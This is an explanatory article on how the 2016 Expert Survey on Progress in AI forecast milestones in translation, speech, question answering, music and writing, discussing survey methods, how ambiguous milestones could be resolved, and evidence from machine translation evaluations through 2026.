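# How the 2016 AI expert survey's forecasts for language, music and writing turned out

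## What did the 2016 survey ask about language, music and writing?

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a questionnaire in which 352 machine learning researchers estimated when artificial intelligence would be able to do various tasks that people do. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.) Much of the questionnaire dealt with distant prospects such as machines that outperform people at everything, but it also asked for forecasts on 32 narrow tasks, known as milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Of these, 13 concerned language, speech, music and writing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do or attempt most of those 13 tasks. The forecasts for "within 10 years" came due in mid-2026.

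### Who ran it and who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were then at Oxford and Yale. They wrote to the researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading conferences in machine learning, and collected answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of a May 2017 preprint, reports that 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied.

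Because the response rate was low, people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The organisers tried to limit this by not naming the survey's topic in the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who had not replied. Respondents had fewer citations and had spent less time in the field, an average of 8.6 years against 11.1 for non-respondents. Grace and colleagues considered the differences small and ruled out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not from other traits. About 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so most were probably judging the big company labs from outside.

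The survey form, preserved as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, had seven parts and an estimated completion time of 12 minutes. Every tenth person who finished received $250. The milestones were in the fifth part, where each respondent saw four of the 32, chosen at random, so nobody forecast all 13 of the language, music and writing milestones. Few people can have spent more than a minute or two on any of them.

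### What "feasible" meant, and the two ways of asking

Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible, not when a product would go on sale or a machine's song would enter the charts. Under the survey's definition, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces along with the results, a task is feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ..." if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone has reached it, which makes some milestones hard to judge.

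About half of the respondents answered in the fixed-probabilities framing. They saw a task and wrote down how many years would pass before it had a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. The other half answered in the fixed-years framing: they saw the same task and wrote down how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The journal paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the form itself has 20.)

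The two framings produced different forecasts, although in principle they are equivalent. Anyone with a settled opinion about a task has, in effect, a curve that shows the probability rising over the years, and each framing takes three points from it. For telephone banking, the median respondent who supplied years put a 90% chance on machines matching human operators within ten years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities put that chance at 40%. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reported that for most of the tasks and occupations in the survey, people gave later forecasts when they supplied probabilities than when they supplied years.

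Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to trust one framing over the other, so they combined them. For each respondent, they fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, to the three answers. They then averaged the curves of everyone who had seen a given milestone, in either framing, and took the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50% as the aggregate forecast. The paper calls this year a "median", which can mislead because it need not match the median respondent's answer.

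### The 13 milestones and their forecasts

The table uses the survey's short names ("Unkn quest" stands for questions whose answer is unknown or disputed) and paraphrases the criteria. The numbers of respondents and the aggregate forecasts come from Grace and colleagues. The last two columns, from AI Impacts, show the median answers for each framing. All years count from 2016.

| Milestone | Criterion | Respondents | Aggregate forecast | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
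|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta | Translate a text from a newly discovered, difficult language into English as well as a team of experts, using one document that exists in both languages and contains all the words | 35 | 16.6 years (2033) | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20% / 50% / 95% |
| Subtitles | Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films, with ordinary training data for other languages | 38 | 10 years (2026) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30% / 50% / 90% |
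| Translate | Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent bilingual who has no skill at translation | 42 | 8 years (2024) | 3 / 7 / 15 | 50% / 65% / 94.5% |
| Phone bank | Serve telephone banking customers as well as human operators do, one-off requests included, without annoying them more | 31 | 8.2 years (2024) | 3 / 6 / 10 | 40% / 75% / 99% |
| Transcribe | Write down speech in a variety of accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person | 33 | 7.8 years (2024) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 65% / 95% / 99% |
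| Read aloud | Turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener cannot tell from a voice actor's | 43 | 9 years (2025) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 90% / 99% |
| Factoid | Answer any easily googled question of simple fact better than an expert on the subject who has internet access | 46 | 7.2 years (2023) | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50% / 82.5% / 99% |
| Open quest | Do the same for easily googled factual questions that are open-ended | 38 | 9.8 years (2026) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 65% / 90% |
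| Unkn quest | Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer | 47 | 10 years (2026) | 4 / 10 / 17.5 | 40% / 70% / 90% |
| Essay | Write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors | 42 | 9.6 years (2026) | 2 / 7 / 15 | 25% / 50% / 90% |
| Top forty | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 and output it as finished audio | 38 | 11.4 years (2027) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 27.5% / 50% / 90% |
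| Taylor | Produce a song that experienced listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | 41 | 10.8 years (2027) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 60% / 75% / 99% |
| Novel | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 27 | 33 years (2049) | 10 / 30 / 50 | 1% / 25% / 62.5% |

The survey had three question-answering milestones, Factoid, Open quest and Unkn quest. One example for Factoid is the name of the poison in oleander plants, and one for Open quest is what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on. For both, the system has to find its answer on the internet and beat an expert who can also look things up. Unkn quest covers questions such as whether the thylacine is extinct or how safe it is to see a chiropractor, and the system only has to give "good answers", not beat a human. The sample question for a separate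 milestone, Essay, is how whaling affected the industrial revolution.

How optimistic these forecasts were depends on the column. In the aggregate forecast, nine of the 13 milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible by 2026. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 11 did, though the median answer for seven of those was exactly ten years, which suggests that respondents were picking a round number. In the fixed-years framing, six did. The ten-year probabilities in that framing add up to 5.1, so respondents who were given it expected very roughly five of the 13 milestones to be feasible by mid-2026.

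In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) counted how many of the 32 tasks the median respondent expected within ten years, and found 28 in one framing of the question and 16 in the other. Only four tasks were expected to take more than ten years in both framings: Rosetta, Novel and two mathematical tasks. Grace concluded that the guesses were "not super reliable" but probably better than nothing.

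The figures for single milestones are even less reliable, because few people answered about each one. The numbers of respondents for all 32 milestones add up to 1,200, which is what 300 people answering four questions each would produce. So the published count for a milestone almost certainly combines both framings, and each median in the last two columns probably rests on between a dozen and two dozen people. Transcribe and Taylor break the general pattern, but that may only be because the samples are so small. For those two, respondents who gave probabilities were more optimistic, putting the chance at ten years at 65% and 60%, while those who gave dates put the even chance at exactly ten years.

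Novel is the outlier in the table. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave it a 1% chance of happening within ten years, and the aggregate forecast put it 23 years after the school essay. A reader commenting on Grace's post about the first results asked whether being able to write a good essay was already most of the way to writing a bestseller.

### What computers could do in mid-2016

The respondents were extrapolating from systems that did some of this work tolerably and some hardly at all. Translation was among the stronger areas. Google's public service still used phrase-based translation, a statistical method that finds likely translations for short runs of words and joins them. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), people fluent in both languages rated its output from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). It averaged 4.89 from English to Spanish, compared with 5.50 for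 human translators, and 3.69 from Chinese to English, compared with 4.64. The neural network that Google announced in that paper, about three months after the survey closed, raised these scores to 5.43 and 4.26. But the raters saw isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, and the paper left longer and harder texts for later work.

Speech recognition was similarly good in easy conditions and weak in those that the Transcribe milestone specifies. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) compared a system from the Chinese company Baidu with paid human transcribers. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, the system made fewer mistakes than the transcribers in three of four tests. On recordings from buses, cafés and streets, it got 21.8% of words wrong, against 11.8% for the transcribers, and it did clearly worse than they did on three of four groups of accents. Computer voices were also recognisably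 artificial. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the best existing synthetic American English 0.69 points below a real speaker. *WaveNet* (2016), which Google's DeepMind published in September, described a system that cut the gap to 0.34 but still sometimes stressed the wrong word.

Answering questions was harder. In June 2016, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test in which a program reads a Wikipedia passage and picks out the words that answer a question about it. The paper's best program scored 51.0%, measured by how much its answers overlapped with the right ones, and people scored 86.8%. The test was much easier than the survey's Factoid milestone because the program was given the right passage. Scores rose quickly. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records a best score of 67.75 on a slightly revised version of the test in August 2016, and by September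 2018 the best system had passed the human benchmark of 91.22.

On 1 June 2016, while the survey was open, Google's Magenta project, which applied machine learning to art, released a 90-second melody. The melody, the subject of The Next Web's *So, let's talk about this song a Google Brain machine composed* (2016), was far from a finished pop song. The Magenta team also said at the time that for language models "it remains a challenge to carry meaning even across a long paragraph", let alone a story, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google's 'Project Magenta' Art Machine Composes Its First Song* (2016).

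The other curiosity was *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film written by a neural network that its makers called Benjamin. Ross Goodwin, an AI researcher at New York University, trained the network on hundreds of film and television scripts. It broke them down to the letter and learned which letters, words and phrases tend to occur together, as No Film School's *An Algorithm Wrote This Movie, and It's Somehow Amazing* (2016) explained. The script it produced had dialogue and stage directions in the right places but made very little sense. At the first read-through, the people around the table laughed with delight.

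### Language models, from *Sunspring* to late 2026

Benjamin was a small language model, and the systems that now write essays work on the same principle. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, it receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word or piece that did come next, and repeats this billions of times over a vast body of text. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and starts again. Many speech and music generators do something similar with pieces of sound, as *WaveNet* already did.

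Benjamin was small and had no good way to use text from many lines earlier. It was an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, from which distant details tend to fade. In June 2017, a year after the survey, Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer can use any earlier part of the text directly when it makes a prediction. The design also lets many chips share the work of training, so developers could build far larger models.

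OpenAI did so. Its GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could often do a new task, such as translation, after seeing a few examples in its instructions. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a model it had trained further, using human ratings, to follow requests and hold a conversation. The more capable GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Developers have since connected their models to web search and other software, so a model can look up the answer to a factual question, as the Factoid milestone requires. OpenAI's competitors in late 2026 include Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

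## What would count as meeting a milestone?

To score the survey's forecasts, someone must first resolve them by deciding whether each milestone has been met. The milestones are worded loosely enough that two careful people can study the same system and disagree about whether it passes. In 2017, Grace called the 32 tasks "narrow, relatively well defined", which is true compared with a notion like human-level AI.

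The loose wording also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Respondents read only a sentence or two about each milestone, and the survey did not record how they understood it. Someone who took "any" question to mean every question would have given a later date than someone who had ordinary questions in mind, even if the two agreed completely about the future of AI.

### Feasible by when?

Respondents forecast what a leading lab could do, not what any lab would do. A leading lab's success therefore shows that a task was feasible, but if no lab has done it, the task may have been too hard or the labs may have had no reason to try. Levermore (2023) made this point in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which graded the forecasts for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and added that labs may also have met milestones without telling anyone.

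The definition also gives the lab just under a year to do the work, which shifts the dates. Take someone who answered on 28 June 2016, the last day of the survey, and gave the Essay milestone a 25% chance of being feasible within ten years. That forecast came due on 28 June 2026. A lab that started work that day and needed ten months would finish in late April 2027, and its program would show that the task had been feasible in June 2026, before the program existed. For this reason nobody can yet say for certain that a task was not feasible at the ten-year mark. (A hard case would be a lab that succeeds in spring 2027 only because a rival published a discovery the previous autumn. Whether it "could" have done the job in June 2026 is open to argument.)

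A launch date is a late estimate of when a task became feasible. If a lab finished a program in March 2023, the task was feasible by about March 2022. Levermore allowed for this by counting a milestone as feasible on a given date if a lab publicly met it within the following year.

The definition is hardest to apply to tasks that nobody attempts. Rosetta requires a newly discovered language and a single document to decipher it with, and such finds are rare. For Subtitles, a lab would have to train a system to learn a language from subtitled films alone, which it has little reason to do if it can get other material.

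The doubt can last for years, as it did with the survey's milestone for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at new levels within three years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, notes that no program had yet done it. University teams with modest computing power had won the annual contest in most years, so a large lab might have succeeded had it tried. But the organisers suspected that the task was too hard for the methods of the time. The same paper suggests that Essay, Factoid and Read aloud might already be feasible, although its authors knew of nobody who had tested recent systems on them.

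The 2019 survey avoided the problem by asking when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", and Levermore also recommended asking about what has happened instead of what is feasible. Such questions are much easier to resolve, but the forecaster also has to guess whether anyone will try to reach the milestone. A forecast about Angry Birds then becomes largely a forecast of what will interest big labs. "Feasible" was a reasonable choice for organisers who wanted to learn about the technology, but it made the forecasts hard to score.

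### Better than whom, and on how many questions?

The human standard varies among the 13 milestones, from a typical person (Transcribe) or an unskilled bilingual (Translate) to an expert with internet access (Factoid and Open quest) or a team of experts (Rosetta). Subtitles sets no standard of quality, so a rough translation might count.

Grace and colleagues captioned their chart of the forecasts as if every milestone meant matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance", though they referred readers to the full descriptions. By the caption's standard, a machine would have to translate as well as a professional to meet the Translate milestone, which is far more than respondents were forecasting.

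Read aloud and Taylor both require that a listener cannot tell the machine from the real thing, and the result depends on how the test is run. Suppose a listener hears pairs of recordings, one human and one synthetic, and has to pick out the synthetic one. A listener who hears no difference will be right about half the time. But guessing produces 13 or more right answers out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 13 could be chance, and a short test can easily miss a real difference. The survey's wording doesn't specify whether the listener knows that some recordings are synthetic, or how long the recordings are.

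Scope words such as "any" are another source of disagreement. The Factoid milestone is to answer "any" easily googled question better than an expert. If an expert got 970 of 1,000 such questions right and a machine got 990, the machine would be better overall. But if their mistakes were unrelated, there would still be about ten questions that the expert got right and the machine got wrong. The machine would therefore fail on a strict reading of "any", though it would pass comfortably on a looser one.

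The Translate milestone covers "most types of text" and "most popular languages", so it allows exceptions, but the survey doesn't list the types or languages that "most" is measured against. Its examples of difficult languages include Czech, which has around ten million speakers, so "popular" presumably extends well beyond the biggest languages. The Transcribe milestone requires "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" but doesn't specify how many accents or how much noise.

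### Charts, best-seller lists and plagiarism detectors

Top forty and Novel set a commercial standard, since the work has to be good enough for a pop chart or a best-seller list. But songs and books also sell because their authors are famous or their publishers spend heavily on marketing. An excellent song by an unknown program might never find an audience, and people's curiosity about a program might be enough to get a mediocre song onto the chart.

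Allan Dafoe, one of the survey's organisers, later described this problem in general terms in the Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda. Let E be the event that matters and Y the target that forecasters are given. A good target satisfies two conditions:

- P(Y | E) ≈ 1: if the event has happened, the target has almost certainly been reached.
- P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1: if the event has not happened, the target has almost certainly not been reached.

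An AI program could write an excellent song that never enters the Top 40 because the program is unknown, and a song by AI might enter the Top 40 out of curiosity without being as good as typical hits. The 2019 survey nevertheless replaced "good enough to reach" with "reaches" for both the song and the novel, and it dropped the short story. This made the milestones easy to check but tied them more closely to fame and marketing.

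People can also manipulate a target of this kind. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from Rethink Priorities, describes a betting market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The market measured the change in his total tweet count, so deletions lowered the result. During a live stream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and at least one trader made about $30,000. People can similarly try to manipulate a sales chart by buying enough copies of a song or book.

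Some of the standards have changed since 2016. The essay has to "pass plagiarism detectors", which at the time were programs that flagged passages copied from existing texts. A language model that composes new sentences will usually get past them. Companies now also sell detectors that look for signs of AI writing, and an essay that passes the older kind might fail these. The expert in Factoid has internet access, which in 2016 meant a search engine but now also includes chatbots, possibly the one being tested.

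A milestone's wording can guard against such changes. One mathematical milestone in the 2016 survey required theorems publishable in top journals "today". A hacking milestone in the 2019 survey required a program to win a contest against a human team that was not relying on AI tools. None of the 13 milestones about language, music and writing has such a safeguard.

People's own standards may also have shifted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two later surveys, from 2022 and 2023, which kept the "feasible" test and included all the 2016 tasks, even any that the organisers thought AI could already do. It compares the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 of the tasks received later dates. Perhaps the tasks had turned out to be harder than researchers expected, but respondents may also have read a task's description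 more strictly once machines could do the easy part of it.

### How much help, and how reliably?

Suppose a music program produces a song of hit quality once in every 1,000 attempts. If someone generates 1,000 songs and listens to them all, there is a 63% chance that at least one is good enough. Whether the program has met the Top forty milestone depends on how much credit the listener deserves for finding it. The survey's only relevant condition is that the system should output the complete song as an audio file. This probably rules out a program that writes a tune for human musicians to record, but it does not rule out a person who writes the prompt, chooses the best result or supplies the lyrics. The Novel milestone has no such condition, so a person might plan the plot or rewrite weak chapters.

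The organisers did specify such things elsewhere. In AI Impacts' list of the questions, the milestone on theorems requires a machine to prove them "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. A machine playing the computer game StarCraft II has to win at least half the time, and the survey defines high-level machine intelligence in terms of "unaided machines". One could argue that help and occasional success are therefore acceptable wherever the wording does not exclude them, or that nobody would say a program wrote a novel if a person had to rescue it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the survey's wording does not settle which is right.

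### How forecasting sites write their questions

Metaculus is a website where people give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, name a source that will settle the answer, and say what happens in borderline cases or if the source disappears. Writers should also check that someone who could see the future would be able to say definitely whether the event had happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, calls this the Clairvoyance Test. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test, and Metaculus suggests splitting such a question into several specific ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050.

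The survey's milestones do badly on this test because a clairvoyant can see what labs will do, but not what they could have done if they had chosen to. Dafoe's research agenda, written two years after the survey, similarly requires targets to be "unambiguous and publicly observable", so that judges never have to ask what the author meant. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds two relevant checks. The first is whether the question is about a named source or about the truth that the source is supposed to measure, which is unclear for the Top 40 milestone. The second is whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the detailed criteria, as the survey paper's caption does.

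Even carefully written questions sometimes cannot be resolved. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. They built an AI system that wrote 1,499 questions with detailed criteria, and had an expert forecaster check 100 of them. The expert annulled three, all because the necessary data did not exist. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection.

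A precisely worded question can also resolve the wrong way. Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment for security reasons, so the market resolved to "no". Vague questions, on the other hand, can be hard to resolve at all. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They needed an arbiter, who was unsure of the ruling even after making it. Gil concludes that if precise wording is likely to miss the point, it can be better to leave some discretion to a trusted judge. The LessWrong post *Systematizing Epistemics: Principles for Resolving Forecasts* similarly recommends letting the question's intent guide the resolution where ambiguity remains.

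### The essay milestone, rewritten

Without its example, the original Essay milestone is 17 words long. A version that would resolve cleanly might look like this:

> In July 2026, the survey's organisers will choose one publicly available AI program and give it 20 essay questions from that year's high-school history exams. The program may search the internet. It will write one essay of 1,000 to 1,500 words on each question, and nobody will edit the essays or choose between drafts. Three history teachers will mark them, mixed with 20 essays by students, using the 2016 marking scheme of a named exam board and without knowing which essays are which. The answer is "yes" if at least 16 of the program's essays each get the top grade from two or more teachers and have no copied passages detected by the June 2016 version of a named plagiarism checker. If that version no longer runs, the organisers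 will use another checker that only compares essays with existing texts. If they have not held the test by 31 December 2026, the question is void.

In this version, the organisers run the test themselves, so it does not depend on any lab's interest in school essays. It also fixes the standard as of 2016, forbids human help and specifies how often the program must succeed. However, the threshold of 16 essays is arbitrary, and the program that the organisers choose may not be the best available. If a lab has a better one that it has not released, the answer could be "no" even though the task was feasible in the survey's sense. Few respondents would read four questions of this length in a 12-minute survey. The test would also take days to run, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

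### Two readings of each milestone

Any single interpretation of the 2016 survey questions would be partly a matter of taste, so from here on each milestone gets two verdicts, one on a generous reading (the easiest interpretation that its wording allows) and one on a demanding reading (the hardest). If AI has met a reading, the verdict includes the date when that first happened.

| What the wording leaves open | Generous reading | Demanding reading |
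|---|---|---|
| Evidence, if nobody has tried the exact task | Success at closely similar tasks is enough | Someone must have shown the task itself |
| Scope words such as "any" and "most" | Ordinary cases | Hard cases too, with only rare exceptions |
| "Good enough" for a chart or list | The work is as good as others that get there | The work itself gets there |
| Standards that change | As they were in 2016 | As they are when someone tests the system |
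| Human help | A person may write prompts and choose the best result | The system gets the task and nothing more |
| Reliability | One clear success | Success as a matter of routine |

Both readings compare systems with the human named in the question, so for Translate the comparison is always with an unskilled bilingual, not a professional. Each date is when public evidence first appeared, and the task may have become feasible a year or more earlier. Systems that large labs first showed between July and December 2026 still count towards the ten-year mark, because the labs finished them within a year of it.

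## Can AI translate as well as a bilingual person who is not a translator?

To meet the Translate milestone, a machine only has to match a bilingual person with no training in translation, though it has to do so in most popular languages and for most kinds of text. Researchers usually compare machines with professional translators instead, so a machine that matches them has very probably met the milestone, and one that does slightly worse may have met it too.

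### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) presented the evidence. Bilingual raters scored single sentences from a standard set of news articles, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators. The paper also reported that the system scored significantly higher than non-professionals recruited through crowdsourcing. The comparison with non-professionals is closer to the survey's standard, but it covers only one kind of text in one direction. Crowd workers may also be less fluent than the person the survey describes.

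Within months, two groups challenged the claim of parity. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and a human translation. The translators had no clear preference when they judged accuracy one sentence at a time, but when they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version in 52% of cases and the machine's in 37%, and called the rest ties. A system that translates each sentence separately may spell a name in two ways or lose track of who "he" is, and a rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice these errors.

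In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found a flaw in the test. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and such sentences tend to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

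Both rebuttals concerned parity with professionals. Neither showed that the machine was worse than an untrained bilingual.

### How raters score a translation

The main public tests come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects translations of recent texts from dozens of systems and has people rate them. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared the usual methods. In direct assessment, a rater gives each translation an overall score. This is quick but not very reliable. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks every error and records its type and severity. The standard formula then adds up the penalties:

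penalty = 5 × major errors + minor errors

A passage with one major and three minor errors therefore loses 8 points. Error span annotation, which WMT now uses for most languages, is a compromise in which the rater marks each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 66 means that the translation keeps most of the meaning.

Human ratings are much better evidence of translation quality than scores from programs, which are now poor at telling good translations apart. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, checked six traditional scoring programs against the human ratings from 2025. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the raters and 0 means no relation, the best program reached 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues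 (2026), in *In the Blind*, used scoring programs to pick the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh.

### The WMT results from 2022 to 2026

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the WMT comparisons that used MQM and found that the professional human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two human translations for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

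The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the direction Microsoft had tested. The human translation in that direction ranked 12th of 16 in 2023, and raters found at least one error in 87% of its passages. That ranking may reflect a poor human translation as much as good machine translation.

Human translations did better in WMT's main ratings for 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that the human translation was in the winning group in seven of 11 language pairs. A winning group contains the best entry and any others that the ratings cannot reliably separate from it. For English to Spanish, the best machine output was close to flawless.

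The organisers made the 2025 test harder by using a program to pick out difficult news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a translation from a professional agency. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. It matched or beat the professional translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. The table shows eight of the pairs, including ones with Czech, Chinese and Arabic, which are named in the survey as difficult languages.

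| Direction | Raters | Best AI system | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 1 from Charles University | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39 translators and linguists | 88.4 (Algharb) | 82.1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 bilingual crowd workers | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 |
| English to Russian | 6 bilingual crowd workers | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.5 |
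| English to Japanese | 40 translators and linguists | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 8 professional translators | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 professional translators | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 4 bilingual crowd workers | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 |

The choice of raters may still matter, as it did in 2018. In six of the 15 pairs, the raters were professional translators or, for the two pairs that Microsoft handled, a mix of translators and linguists. The professional translation came first or tied for first in five of those six. In the other nine pairs, the raters were crowd workers or a mix of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague, and the professional translation came first in only one. The languages and translation agencies also differed, so this could be a coincidence. But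 some raters worked very fast. The two who judged English to Ukrainian spent an average of 23 seconds on each passage, and the average passage was more than 90 words long.

Even under careful scrutiny by experts, a 2024 AI system was about as good as a professional at translating English into Russian. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues gave 13 professional linguists English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, against 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and found seven times as many errors. They gave the human translation and the best system, from the company Dubformer, the same overall score of 83.9 out of 100. Claude 3.5 came next at 80.6. When errors were counted by MQM's formula, both systems did slightly better than the human. Popov and colleagues concluded that the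 best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy, but that their translations still read less naturally. Most of the team work at Yandex, whose own system was in the comparison and finished behind these two.

For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) recruited raters, who compared translations side by side. Kanojia and colleagues used the published ratings to recalculate the results for 16 language pairs, and human translation from scratch had the highest average. That average is hard to interpret because human versions existed for only six of the pairs.

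A comparison on identical passages is fairer. Kanojia and colleagues had entered a set of machine translations chosen by scoring programs. On passages that had both, raters gave the human translations 83.7 and this set 78.0, a gap of 5.7 points. Across all 16 pairs, the six strongest AI systems beat the same set by an average of 5.9 points. The two gaps come from different passages, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the best systems and the human translators were close to level. By contrast, an AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked human translation from scratch 13th on average, and ranked translations that people had made by correcting machine output highest.

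### Where machine translation is still weak

Speech had the lowest scores in 2025. The systems usually translated from automatic transcripts, so errors in the transcripts carried over into the translations. In 2026, the set that Kanojia and colleagues had entered was 14.3 points behind human translators on speech and 3.6 points behind on everything else. Stronger systems also scored lower when the source was more than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot. This matters less for the milestone, which concerns types of text.

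Literary text had the highest scores in 2025, but the English material was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. They also pointed out that a rater who marks errors may give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice. Zhang, Zhao and Eger found this problem in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024). Students who marked errors with MQM preferred published human translations to those of the best language models only about 42% of the time, while professional translators who gave overall scores preferred the human translations about 94% of the time. The models' versions were more literal and less varied. However, most untrained bilinguals would also do badly against a published literary translator.

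Literal translation also affects idioms. In the 2025 evaluation, a researcher with translation experience reviewed 40 documents in Serbian and marked exceptionally idiomatic passages. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's, and around 1% or less in GPT-4.1's and Claude 4's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the highest share, 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. Gemini made fewer errors than the human translator and received a higher overall score.

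The worst failures are in languages with little written material online. In the Maasai test, Gemini and the professional translator both scored below 10 out of 100, and the organisers called the translations largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, a language from a different family that many Maasai people also speak. With Egyptian Arabic, some systems slipped into standard written Arabic, and Gemini scored only 60.6, far behind GPT-4.1. But Maasai is not a popular language, and Egyptian Arabic is a harder test than the formal Arabic used in most documents.

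### Has AI met the Translate milestone?

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) is the study closest to the survey's standard. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with junior, mid-level and senior professional translators in several language pairs and subject areas. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the others. A junior professional should be at least as good as the person in the survey's standard, who is fluent in both languages but has no skill at translation. GPT-4 did worse in languages with less training data and tended to translate too literally.

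On the generous reading, AI had therefore met the milestone by July 2024, when Yan and colleagues published their results. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, so the task was feasible earlier, and the aggregate forecast of 2024 was about right. Microsoft's comparison with non-professionals is too narrow to date the milestone to 2018, because it covered only one direction and one kind of text, and the milestone covers "most" of both.

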